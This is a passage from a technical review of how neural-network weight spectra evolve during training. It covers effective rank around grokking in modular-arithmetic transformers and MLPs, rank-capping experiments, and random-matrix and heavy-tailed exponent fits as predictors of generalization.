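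The evidence is mixed on whether singular values grow in stages under Adam. *Combining Explicit and Implicit Regularization for Efficient Learning in Deep Networks* (2023) compared Adam with gradient descent on recovering 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5, and found that singular values grew much more evenly under Adam at every depth tested. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) found that on five-dimensional linear regression, Adam still learned the modes in staggered order, strongest first.

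The disagreement may come from how the modes are spread across the weights. If each weight belonged to a single mode, Adam would move all the weights at about the same speed, and the modes would grow together as they do under Muon. But when every weight carries a mixture of modes, the strongest mode dominates most gradients and can still grow first. A smooth rank curve under Adam therefore does not rule out mode-by-mode learning. Training the same network with plain gradient descent from smaller initial weights would be a useful comparison.

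## Reading a rank that falls around grokking

Networks with ordinary random initial weights start with a high effective rank. In many grokking experiments the effective rank then falls at about the time test accuracy rises, and some researchers have proposed that a pressure towards low rank causes grokking. More recent experiments suggest that in transformers the fall is part of the transition, not its cause. In one small MLP, the fall depends mainly on the optimizer's epsilon.

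### Low rank in grokking and in larger networks

In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) tracked the singular values of every weight matrix while training a transformer on modular addition and a 12-layer MLP on MNIST digits. In both networks, the effective rank of all the matrices fell at the same time as the validation loss. Without enough weight decay, the rank didn't fall and the networks didn't grok.

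Their curves plot the entropy of the singular values instead of its exponential, the effective rank, which makes changes look smaller. If a matrix goes from 128 equal nonzero singular values to 64, its effective rank halves, but the entropy falls only from 4.85 to 4.16, or 14%.

Yunis and colleagues also studied networks that don't grok: convolutional networks for classifying images, UNets for generating them, LSTMs (a recurrent design) for speech recognition, and transformers for language. Large singular values grew faster than small ones, so the effective rank fell, and the directions with the largest singular values stabilized well before training ended. More weight decay made the rank fall further. Networks trained on random labels ended with a higher rank than those trained on true labels.

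Weight decay alone leaves the effective rank unchanged, so when it lowers the rank during training, it must do so by removing directions that the gradients don't maintain. The exact equations for linear networks don't fully describe this process, because they assume that neighbouring layers have matching singular directions. In his thesis, Yunis reports that the match was weak in the larger networks.

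This is good evidence that falling rank is common, but weaker evidence that it is related to generalization. Yunis took the training settings from published work, so the larger networks all generalized well and could not be compared with ones that didn't. The random-label networks had a different task to learn, which could change the rank by itself.

### When the rank falls in a transformer

Mehendale and Chopra trained their transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 97 with weight decay 1, using 30 random seeds. They set the grokking threshold at 95% test accuracy, and 29 runs reached it within 25,000 steps. All 29 had fitted their training data by step 250, but they grokked anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. If the rank falls because of memorization, it should therefore fall at about the same step in every run, whereas if it falls because of generalization, it should fall later in runs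 that grok later.

The effective rank of $W_{\rm in}$, the matrix that feeds the hidden neurons, fell twice. Weight decay caused the first fall by erasing the random starting weights, of which only 2% were left by step 4,000. The rank then levelled off at about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network was close to grokking. To isolate the later, sharper fall, Mehendale and Chopra ignored everything before step 4,000 and looked for the step at which the rank fell fastest.

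That step tracked the grokking step with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.02. It came 905 steps after grokking on average, with a standard deviation of 506 steps. Its distance from the memorization step varied much more, with a standard deviation of 4,234 steps. The measure was defined on the first 15 seeds, and the other 15 gave a similar average lag of 850 steps. The smoothing method can date a sudden drop up to 500 steps too early, so the true lag may be longer.

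However, the late fall began about 1,900 steps before the 95% threshold. By then, test accuracy averaged 34% and had already reached 10% in 28 of the 29 runs. The fall therefore starts before grokking if the threshold is 95% and after it if the threshold is 10%. It is safer to say that the rank falls during the transition than after it.

The share of the fall that comes after grokking also depends on where the plot starts. Measured from the plateau, 63% of the fall in the rank of $W_{\rm in}$ came after grokking. Measured from step 0, only about a third did, because the total then includes the decay of the initial weights. A plot of the whole run can therefore make it look as if the network compressed mostly before it generalized.

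### Runs that memorize without grokking

Seven of the transformers fitted their training data but did not grok within 25,000 steps. One had the usual weight decay of 1, three had 0.3 and three had 0.1. After step 4,000, the effective rank of $W_{\rm in}$ fell by 15–23% in these runs, compared with 60% on average in the runs that grokked. Its fastest rate of fall was also two to five times lower.

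Mehendale and Chopra also compared runs at the same training step. They counted the directions that hold 99% of the squared norm of $W_{\rm in}$, for runs with a weight decay of 1:

| Step | Runs that had not yet grokked | Runs that had grokked | Run that never grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 | 43 | 84 |
| 12,500 | 72 | 32 | 86 |
| 15,000 | 67 | 22 | 81 |

Weight decay and the amount of training are the same within each row, so neither can explain the difference between the columns. This comparison is stronger than the one between 60% and 15–23%, because in that one, six of the seven runs that didn't grok had weaker decay. At a decay of 0.1, two-thirds of the random starting weights were still there at step 4,000, so part of the later fall in those runs came from the starting weights. But the table has only one run with a decay of 1 that failed to grok. That run had reached 8% test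 accuracy by the end, and the runs with a decay of 0.3 had reached 9–13%, so some of them might have grokked with more training.

A matrix in these transformers can end up with low rank whether or not the network groks. The query matrix had rank 4 at the end of training in every run, including those that didn't grok. The network gives its answer at the equals sign, which is the same symbol in every sum, so each of the four heads uses only one query vector. Gradients maintain that one direction per head, and weight decay removes the others.

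### An MLP whose rank falls because its norm grows

The fall in rank has a different cause in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP. They trained it on 35% of the same addition table with squared-error loss, a weight decay of 0.01 and an activation that squares its input. The network fitted its training data around step 9,100 and grokked around step 12,600. Between those steps, the effective rank of its first layer rose slightly, from 114.6 to about 116. The rank first dropped 1% below its peak around step 19,000 and reached 104 by step 100,000. It fell after grokking in all 15 runs, and in all 30 runs on multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113.

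Weight decay didn't cause this fall. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the norm of the first layer grew from 731 to 1,059. The layer's largest singular value rose from 112 to 218, while its 63 weakest directions barely changed. As in the earlier worked example, increasing the largest singular values lowers effective rank, just as shrinking the smallest ones does.

The top grew because the outputs were still too small. Squared-error loss asks for an output of 1 for the correct answer, but the typical correct output at step 20,000 was 0.60, so larger weights still lowered the loss. By then the gradients were very small. For at least 87% of the weights, √*v* (the root of Adam's running average of squared gradients) was below epsilon, so Adam's step became

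$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} \approx \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\hat m.$$

This is gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of η/ε, or 100,000 for η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Slingshots also depend on small gradients and a small epsilon, but here the weights grew smoothly.

To test this explanation, Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different optimizers and matched decay per step. Test accuracy stayed at 100% in every run in the table.

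| Optimizer after step 20,000 | Effective learning rate | Norm of first layer | Largest singular value | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 726 | 111 | 115.1 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 658 | 85 | 117.8 |
| Gradient descent | 1,000 | 662 | 85 | 117.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 775 | 120 | 114.8 |
| Gradient descent | 10,000 | 783 | 126 | 114.6 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 | 1,040 | 203 | 104.8 |
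| Gradient descent with momentum | 100,000 | 1,093 | 216 | 103.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁹ | up to 1,000,000 | 1,582 | 318 | 94.7 |

Under AdamW, epsilon sets the effective learning rate, and the final effective rank varied with that rate from about 95 to 118 in networks that all generalized perfectly. Adam and gradient descent gave nearly the same weights when their effective learning rates matched, so the fall in rank doesn't depend on Adam itself.

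More weight decay also made this fall smaller, the opposite of what Yunis and colleagues found. Without decay, the effective rank dropped by 14.9% after grokking. With a decay of 0.1, it dropped by only 0.5%, because decay held back the growth of the strongest directions. The grokking step moved only slightly, from 12,700 to 13,400. A network can therefore grok with almost no fall in effective rank.

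As a control, Mehendale and Chopra trained five MLPs on random labels. The effective rank of these MLPs fell by 1.1%, compared with 10.5% in the MLPs that grokked. However, the random-label MLPs ended with only 84% training accuracy, so they hadn't fully memorized their data.

### Capping the rank

If low rank caused grokking, forcing a matrix to have low rank from the start should bring grokking forward. The usual way to do this is to replace a matrix *W* with a product,

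$$W = AB,$$

where *A* has *r* columns and *B* has *r* rows. The product can't have a rank above *r*, whatever values training gives to the factors.

But writing a matrix as a product changes how it learns even when *r* is large enough to allow full rank. Each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factor, so strong directions grow faster, as in the two-layer linear networks. Weight decay also acts differently, because it now applies to *A* and *B*:

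$$\lVert A\rVert_F^2 + \lVert B\rVert_F^2 \ \ge\ 2\,\lVert AB\rVert_*,$$

where the right side is twice the nuclear norm. A direction with a singular value of 4 can be split into factors of strength 2 and 2, whose squares sum to 8. Decay on the factors therefore favours low rank without any cap. To measure the effect of the cap alone, the comparison has to be with a product that allows full rank, called a factorized control.

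Mehendale and Chopra's MLP shows how much the control matters. The table gives the average grokking step over three seeds.

| First layer | Grokking step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 12,483 |
| Product, *r* = 128 (full-rank control) | 1,667 |
| Product, *r* = 64 | 2,450 |
| Product, *r* = 32 | 4,133 |
| Product, *r* = 16 or 8 | did not grok in 100,000 steps |

A cap of 32 seems to make grokking three times faster than it is with the ordinary matrix, but it makes grokking 2.5 times slower than it is with the factorized control. The speed-up therefore came entirely from writing the matrix as a product.

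In the transformer, the product instead delayed grokking from step 10,500 to step 14,100 for $W_{\rm in}$. Mehendale and Chopra suggest that this is because the transformer's weight decay of 1 makes the nuclear-norm penalty strong, while the MLP's weight decay of 0.01 makes it negligible. The next table shows their caps on $W_{\rm in}$ and the embedding, with five seeds each.

| Rank limit | $W_{\rm in}$: runs that grokked | $W_{\rm in}$: grokking step | Embedding: runs that grokked | Embedding: grokking step |
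|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | – |

The solution needs only about 13 directions in $W_{\rm in}$ and 8 in the embedding, so most of these caps are high enough to allow it. None of the caps on $W_{\rm in}$ clearly sped up grokking, and 15 of the 20 runs with a capped embedding never reached the threshold.

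The average steps include only the runs that grokked, which makes some capped settings look faster than they were. The 12,500 in the last row comes from a single run. The embedding results are erratic, with one success at a cap of 32 and four at 24. The embedding control needed 18,050 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 5,900, so some of the failed embedding runs might have grokked after the 25,000-step limit.

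Mehendale and Chopra also added a nuclear-norm penalty to the MLP's loss from the start. The penalty cut the effective rank to 78.5 by step 11,500, compared with 115.9 without it, but delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Penalties at least three times as strong prevented the network from learning at all. Notsawo and colleagues got grokking from a nuclear-norm penalty, but they used it in place of weight decay. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP groks without weight decay, so it did not need the penalty to grok.

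Low-rank penalties may still help elsewhere. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) reports that such a penalty can strengthen the tendency towards low rank, especially when there is little training data and the scale of the weights doesn't affect the output. It also notes that its results need testing with more random seeds and don't show that the fall in rank causes generalization.

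### Counting directions by accuracy and by outputs

The effective rank describes a matrix, but it doesn't show how many directions the network needs. The accuracy-based and output-based counts defined earlier, $d_{0.99}$ and $d_{\rm out}$, measure this directly.

In the MLP the two counts disagree, and the table follows them through training for its first layer, which has 128 directions.

| Step | Directions to keep accuracy | Directions to keep outputs | Median margin | Effective rank |
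|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 119 | 122 | 0.03 | 115.8 |
| 20,000 | 65 | 122 | 0.47 | 114.4 |
| 100,000 | 89 | 127 | 0.61 | 104.0 |

The accuracy count fell by almost half after grokking only because the margins grew. An untrained network needed 116 to keep its outputs and one trained on random labels needed 123, so a count above 120 is unrelated to generalization.

The output count stays so high because of the loss function. The target has a 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96, so it contains every frequency equally. Removing one frequency removes a cosine and a sine, or 2/97 of the squared size, which changes the outputs by √(2/97) ≈ 14%. This exceeds the 10% allowed, so the network can't drop even one frequency. With cross-entropy, where the outputs don't have to match fixed targets, the MLP's output count fell to between 70 and 81, but only long after grokking.

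Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the accuracy count rose from 65 to 89 while the effective rank fell. Keeping the top 65 directions preserved 99% of test accuracy at step 20,000 but only 58% at step 100,000. The activation squares its input, which multiplies strong and weak directions together, so removing the weak ones changed the outputs more as the strong ones grew. A falling effective rank therefore doesn't guarantee that the network can work with fewer directions.

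In the transformer, the two counts agree. After grokking, 8 to 13 directions per matrix were enough to preserve either accuracy or the outputs in the embedding, $W_{\rm in}$, $W_{\rm out}$ and the unembedding. The embedding used about four frequencies, which accounts for eight directions. Three thousand steps before grokking, when test accuracy was 16%, preserving the outputs took 27 to 53 directions per matrix. The runs that never grokked still needed two to nine times as many directions as the grokked ones.

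Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing subspace crystallization. They also computed Nanda and colleagues' restricted and excluded losses, which gives the order of events around the grokking step:

| Event | Average steps from grokking |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss halfway down (the generalizing circuit forms) | −1,966 |
| Late fall in the effective rank of $W_{\rm in}$ begins | −1,888 |
| Excluded loss halfway up (the memorizing circuit disappears) | −1,026 |
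| Output count of $W_{\rm in}$ halfway down | −862 |
| Test accuracy reaches 95% | 0 |
| Effective rank of $W_{\rm in}$ falls fastest | +905 |

The outputs stopped depending on the extra directions of $W_{\rm in}$ about 1,800 steps before the effective rank fell fastest. Weight decay could account for this gap. Once a direction no longer affects the outputs, the gradients stop maintaining it, and decay shrinks it to about 17% of its size in 1,800 steps. Effective rank is sensitive to small singular values, so it keeps falling as these directions shrink.

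### Singular-value gaps on Dyck and SCAN

These experiments all use modular arithmetic. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) studies two other tasks on which small transformers grok. In the Dyck task, the network reads a sequence of 24 brackets and gives the nesting depth at each bracket, after training on 50 sequences. In SCAN, it translates commands such as "jump twice" into a list of actions, after training on 2,048 examples.

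Xu tracked the gap between the two largest singular values of a query matrix, $\sigma_1 - \sigma_2$, with three seeds per task. A wide gap means one direction dominates.

| Task | Gap at the start | Gap at the end, weight decay 1 | Range of the gap, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 0.03 | up to 1.89 | 0.03–0.14 |
| SCAN | 0.03 | 0.19–0.62 | 0.003–0.033 |

The gap was still small when the networks grokked, and it kept widening for thousands of steps afterwards. One Dyck run reached 95% test accuracy at step 600. At step 20,000, the matrix's largest singular value was 1.24 and the next was below 0.001, so the matrix was almost rank 1. Xu concludes that the fall in rank comes from weight decay acting on a network that has already generalized.

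The control runs can't confirm this. They had no weight decay and also did not grok, so we can't tell which difference opened the gap. Decay can't have done it alone, since it shrinks $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ by the same fraction and so narrows the gap between them. Gradients must have kept one direction strong while decay removed the rest. A run that keeps the decay but never groks, like Mehendale and Chopra's, would be a better control.

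The step at which Xu's models grok also depends on the definition of grokking. The analysis of singular values uses the first step with 95% test accuracy, which is 600, 1,400 and 1,000 for the three Dyck seeds. Elsewhere in the same work, grokking requires 98% in three evaluations in a row, and the same seeds grok at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The late widening of the gap continues after grokking under both definitions, but the choice of definition could reverse a claim about which change came first. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the gap opened before grokking, so the order may also depend on the task.

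### Description length

Compressing a network's weights and counting the bits that remain also measures how simple the network is, without using singular values. According to Mehendale and Chopra, DeMoss and colleagues found in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) that this description length falls around the jump in test accuracy.

A low-rank matrix has a short description because relatively few numbers determine it. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but if its rank is 13, it is determined by 13 × (128 + 512 − 13) = 8,151 numbers, about an eighth as many. A full-rank matrix can also have a short description, for example if many of its weights are exactly zero.

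Description length should have some of the same problems, however. Weights have to be rounded before they can be compressed, and leftover random weights that decay has shrunk far enough will round to zero. The description then gets shorter even if the network hasn't learned anything new. Mehendale and Chopra ran their timing and rank-cap tests only on singular values, so it is not yet known whether description length falls before or after grokking in those runs.

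### Signature, cause or by-product of decay

The evidence against low rank as the cause of grokking is good but incomplete. The rank caps show that starting with low rank doesn't help, at least for modular addition, but they leave open whether a transformer could grok if its rank never fell. One could test this by preventing the late fall, for example by turning off weight decay for the weak directions of $W_{\rm in}$ once the generalizing circuit starts to form. The MLP result suggests that a network can grok without the fall, but the MLP's solution uses nearly every direction anyway.

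In the first 4,000 steps of the transformer runs, the fall in rank is a by-product of weight decay. Decay alone doesn't fully explain the later fall, because the transformers that grokked lost far more directions than the one that didn't, with the same decay and number of steps. Decay removes the directions that the gradients stop maintaining, and which directions those are depends on the solution the network has found. In transformers with strong decay, the late fall is therefore a sign of the switch to the generalizing solution.

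It is a late signature, though. By the time the fall began in Mehendale and Chopra's runs, test accuracy was usually already rising, so the effective rank would have confirmed grokking but not forecast it. To use it that way, someone with a series of checkpoints can take these steps:

1. Discard the period in which decay erases the starting weights. The random part shrinks to 2% after about 4/(ηλ) steps, which is 4,000 at a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, but 400,000 at a decay of 0.01.
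2. Plot the largest and smallest singular values separately. If the rank falls because the largest ones grow, as in the MLP, compare √*v* with epsilon before connecting the fall with generalization.
3. Count the directions needed to keep the outputs on the training inputs, and compare the count with that of an untrained network.
4. Train a run with the same decay that memorizes but doesn't generalize, for example on random labels, and check that its rank falls less.

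## Fitting random-matrix and heavy-tailed models to a weight spectrum

Random-matrix theory predicts the spectrum a matrix would have if its weights were independent random numbers. A difference between that prediction and a trained matrix's spectrum therefore suggests an effect of training. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) applied this comparison to a wide range of networks. Martin, Mahoney and later co-authors also proposed that the shape of the spectrum's upper end can be used, without test data, to judge how well a network generalizes. Martin wrote WeightWatcher, the open-source tool that computes these statistics, and much of the favourable evidence comes from his own papers.

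### The spectrum of a random matrix

Take a weight matrix *W* with *N* rows and *M* columns, transposed if necessary so that *N* is at least *M*. The correlation matrix is

$$X = \frac{1}{N}\,W^{\top}W.$$

Its eigenvalues are $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/N$, so the singular values are all one needs to compute them. (In this section λ is an eigenvalue, not the weight decay coefficient.)

If the entries of *W* are independent with mean zero and variance *s*², and the matrix is large, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law:

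$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{Q}{2\pi s^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = s^2\left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2, \qquad Q = \frac{N}{M}.$$

No eigenvalues lie outside the two edges. With unit variance, a 512 × 128 matrix (*Q* = 4) has edges at (1 − ½)² = 0.25 and (1 + ½)² = 2.25, and a square matrix has edges at 0 and 4.

In a finite matrix the upper edge is slightly blurred. Martin and Mahoney give the size of the blur as about $\lambda_+^{2/3}M^{-2/3}/\sqrt{Q}$, which is 0.03 for the 512 × 128 matrix. An eigenvalue of 2.3 could therefore be due to chance, but 3 is a clear outlier.

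The variance has to be estimated from the bulk, the part of the spectrum that looks random, because outliers inflate the variance of the whole matrix. If the 128 eigenvalues average 1 and the largest is 20, the other 127 average 0.85, which puts the upper edge at 1.91. Using the overall variance would put the edge at 2.25 and miss any outliers between the two values.

The fit also has to be repeated at every checkpoint when training uses weight decay. Decay shrinks the random starting weights by some factor and their eigenvalues by the square of that factor. After 4,000 steps at the usual grokking settings, an upper bulk edge that starts at 2.25 falls below 0.001, so more eigenvalues lie above it even if the learned directions haven't changed.

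### Fitting a power law to the tail

In larger networks, Martin and Mahoney often found no Marchenko–Pastur curve that fitted. The density of large eigenvalues instead fell off roughly as a power law,

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for } \lambda \ge \lambda_{\min}.$$

When the tail exponent α is 2, doubling the eigenvalue divides the density by 4, and when α is 3, it divides the density by 8. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail, in which very large eigenvalues are more common.

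Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, describe how WeightWatcher fits α:

1. Choose a candidate start of the tail, $\lambda_{\min}$, and keep the *n* eigenvalues above it.
2. Compute the α that makes these eigenvalues most likely. Without an upper limit on the tail, this is

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

3. Find the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fraction of kept eigenvalues below any value and the fraction that the fitted law predicts.
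4. Repeat for other candidates and keep the start with the smallest distance.

The choice of starting point matters a great deal. This table shows the result of applying steps 1 to 3 to the Marchenko–Pastur law with *Q* = 4 and unit variance, which describes a purely random matrix and has no power-law tail.

| Start of tail | Share of eigenvalues kept | Fitted α | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|
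| 0.5 | 81% | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 45% | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| 1.75 | 10% | 10.7 | 0.13 |

Starting the power-law fit too low in the spectrum makes a random matrix look like a well-trained one. Of these three starts, the rule picks the last, and the large α correctly marks the matrix as random. Starting too high makes a matrix with a power-law tail look random. Prakash and Martin warn that a start that is too high leaves too short a tail and inflates α.

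Fits to few eigenvalues are imprecise. For a fit to *n* eigenvalues, the standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√*n*, so an α of 2 has an error of 0.1 with 100 eigenvalues and 0.28 with 13. The fit in the third row uses only about 13 eigenvalues of a 128-column matrix and gives α = 10.7 ± 2.7. With so few points, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.13 could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't rule out a power law.

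This is a problem for the small networks in grokking experiments. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, the solution used about 13 of a matrix's 128 directions. Those 13 eigenvalues are better described as a group of outliers than as a tail. Output layers can have even fewer eigenvalues in total, and Martin and Mahoney left out one that had only 10.

Martin and Mahoney tested the method on random matrices with power-law entries and found that it works reasonably well only for α between about 1.5 and 3.5. They recommend first checking that the spectrum is a straight line on a log-log plot.

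### Phases of training and the ideal exponent

Martin and Mahoney sorted weight spectra into five phases plus a pathological sixth, in order of increasing departure from randomness. They assigned spectra to phases partly by eye.

| Phase | Spectrum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur law fits everything | untrained weights |
| Bleeding-out | some eigenvalues lie just above the upper edge | edge of the bulk in LeNet5, a 1998 digit classifier |
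| Bulk plus spikes | random bulk with separate outliers | LeNet5 |
| Bulk-decay | the upper edge blurs into a tail | first fully connected layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier |
| Heavy-tailed | power law, with no visible edge | AlexNet's other two fully connected layers |
| Rank collapse | a few huge eigenvalues, many near zero | small AlexNet with an extreme norm penalty |

They produced all of these phases in a small version of AlexNet. Reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 steadily changed the spectra of its fully connected layers from random-like to heavy-tailed, while test accuracy rose.

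Prakash and Martin assign ranges of α to these phases. An α above about 5 or 6 means the layer is random-like or has a bulk with spikes. Between 2 and that threshold, correlations are building up and the layer typically generalizes better. They call 2 the ideal value and associate values below 2 with overfitting. The upper threshold is approximate because it depends on the matrix's aspect ratio *Q*, and it lies outside the range in which Martin and Mahoney found the fit reliable.

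A network whose weight spectrum has a random-looking bulk can still generalize well, because a few strong directions can be enough on an easy task. In the fully connected layer of LeNet5 that Martin and Mahoney analysed, most eigenvalues lay in a Marchenko–Pastur bulk below 3.5, with outliers reaching about 25, and the network had a test accuracy of 99.25%.

The argument for 2 as the ideal value comes from Martin and Hinrichs's *SETOL* (2025), short for "semi-empirical theory of learning". It adapts a model from statistical physics in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, replacing the student's weight vector with a weight matrix and using the trained layer as the teacher. In this theory, the boundary between the best generalization and overfitting occurs where the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1, as 8, 2, ½ and ⅛ do.

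This condition does not involve α, but empirically it usually holds when α is close to 2. *SETOL* also reports that keeping only the tail directions reproduces the network's training accuracy. This suggests that the tail contains what the network uses to fit its training data, but training accuracy doesn't show whether the network generalizes.

### Correlation traps and the shuffling test

A weight spectrum can have a heavy tail either because the matrix contains a few very large weights or because its ordinary-sized weights are arranged so that many columns resemble one another. Randomly shuffling the matrix's entries distinguishes these cases because it keeps the weights but destroys their arrangement.

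If the heavy tail comes from how the weights are arranged in the matrix, the spectrum should follow the Marchenko–Pastur law after the entries are randomly shuffled. Prakash and Martin call any eigenvalue that remains far above the upper edge after shuffling a correlation trap. WeightWatcher shuffles each layer, fits the bulk of the spectrum, and counts the eigenvalues too far above the edge to be random fluctuations.

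A single oversized weight can create a trap. In a 512 × 128 matrix with unit variance, one entry of 100 contributes 100²/512 ≈ 20 to the largest eigenvalue wherever shuffling puts it, which places that eigenvalue far above the bulk's upper edge of 2.25. A nonzero average weight can also create a trap, because shuffling preserves the average. Shifting every entry by 0.3 adds an eigenvalue of about 0.3² × 128 ≈ 12. Despite its name, a trap therefore reflects a property of the individual weights, such as their size or average, that remains after shuffling removes all correlations between columns.

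According to *SETOL*, traps harm generalization. Prakash and Martin's main evidence is that traps appear in long training runs alongside a late fall in test accuracy (anti-grokking). For a finished model, comparing the largest weights and the average weight with those of the initialization helps identify what caused a trap.

### Whether the exponent predicts quality

Comparing finished models by their spectra is difficult because a smaller α does not always mean a better model. In Martin and Mahoney's 2018 fits, α was 3.02 for the final layer of AlexNet and between 3.34 and 3.57 for the final layers of five ResNets, which are more accurate image classifiers. The 152-layer ResNet is more accurate than the 18-layer one, but its α was higher, at 3.52 compared with 3.34. The final layers also differ in shape, which can change α by itself.

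Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, avoided a plain average of α, which they had found less reliable. They weighted each layer's exponent by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l \,\log_{10}\lambda_l^{\max},$$

where *L* is the number of layers. Across more than 50 pretrained image classifiers, this average correlated well with reported test accuracy within families such as VGG and ResNet.

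The weighted average depends on scale as well as shape. A layer with α = 3 contributes 3 if its largest eigenvalue is 10 and 6 if it is 100. Martin and Mahoney argue that $\alpha\log\lambda^{\max}$ is approximately the logarithm of the squared Frobenius norm. They report that the weighted average does somewhat better than the norm, but much of its success could come from tracking the norm.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, repeated the comparison with old and current versions of such models. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, so a value of −1 means that a lower statistic always goes with higher accuracy, as the theory predicts for both versions of α.

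| Image models | α | Weighted α | Squared Frobenius norm | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from the original comparison | 0.54 | −0.87 | −0.88 | 0.48 |
| Current weights, no dropout | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.71 |
| Models with dropout | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, affects the last layer in the third group. The plain exponent never predicts accuracy in the expected direction by more than 0.08, and in three groups a larger α goes with a better model. The weighted exponent works on the original models but has the wrong sign on current ones. It nearly matches the squared norm in every row, which suggests that it mostly measures scale. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers may have over-regularized the current weights while optimizing them for performance.

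The last column is their own statistic, which they derive from Bayesian statistics. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to its training data, averaged over possible weights. For a regression network that fits its data exactly, they show that models can be compared on it using the last layer alone. With the best choice of one scale parameter, it equals a constant plus

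$$\frac12 \ln \frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}},$$

where the eigenvalues are those of $W^{\top}W$. Lower is better. Singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give eigenvalues of 16, 4, 1 and 1, with an arithmetic mean of 5.5 and a geometric mean of 2.83, so this term is 0.33. Doubling the largest singular value raises it to 0.74, and making all four equal lowers it to zero. Heavier tails therefore make this score worse, which sits oddly with the paper's title.

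To explain why heavy tails could still help, Wilson and colleagues use a family of distributions with an adjustable tail. With one of its two parameters fixed, free energy is lowest at a particular tail heaviness and rises beyond it. Free energy is lowest overall as the distribution approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. They point out that random weights won't fit a complex training set, so the best network that does fit it is the one closest to random. In this account a moderate tail is an otherwise undesirable result of fitting the data, whereas Martin and Mahoney treat heavy tails as a sign of good regularization.

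The evidence on language models is limited. Wilson and colleagues found correlations of −0.66 for the Pythia models and −0.77 for Qwen3.5, with six models in each family. At that sample size, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so neither result is significant.

Their results for single training runs look much stronger, with correlations above 0.9 between free energy and test error in an image network. But they set the scale parameter from the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so the calculation needs test data. When they set it from each checkpoint's own weights, the correlation for image networks was very poor.

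The adjustable family still fitted the spectrum of a network trained on randomly permuted labels very well, so a good fit isn't evidence of generalization. The fit also doesn't prove that the tail was heavy, because the family includes the Marchenko–Pastur law as a limit.

Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, tested these statistics for another purpose. They wanted to know how easily an attacker could tell whether a given example was in a network's training data, since memorization makes this easier. They trained 44 MLPs on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on a table of numeric data called Volkert, varying depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. The Spearman correlations with the attack's overall success were:

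| Statistic | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Gap between training and test performance | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The correlation for α was close to zero on one dataset and clearly positive on the other, so α can't serve as a general measure. Stable rank did better than the performance gap, but it also correlated with test accuracy (0.73 and 0.57). Preen and Smith suspect that stable rank mainly reflects network size, since larger matrices tend to have a higher stable rank.

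The exponent α was more consistently related to leakage for attacks with very few false positives. For these attacks, a smaller α went with more leakage on both datasets, with correlations of −0.36 and −0.37. This fits the idea that a heavy tail can indicate memorization, but the effect is weak. Comparing networks of one architecture would show whether it holds when size and depth are constant.

### Where heavy tails come from

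Martin and Mahoney attribute heavy tails to correlations that the network learns from its data. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, describe another mechanism, which does not require the network to learn anything useful. Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient from a random batch of examples, so the step varies. For linear regression with a single weight *w*, inputs *x*, targets *y* and a learning rate η, one step is

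$$w \leftarrow a\,w + b, \qquad a = 1-\eta\,\overline{x^2}, \qquad b = \eta\,\overline{xy},$$

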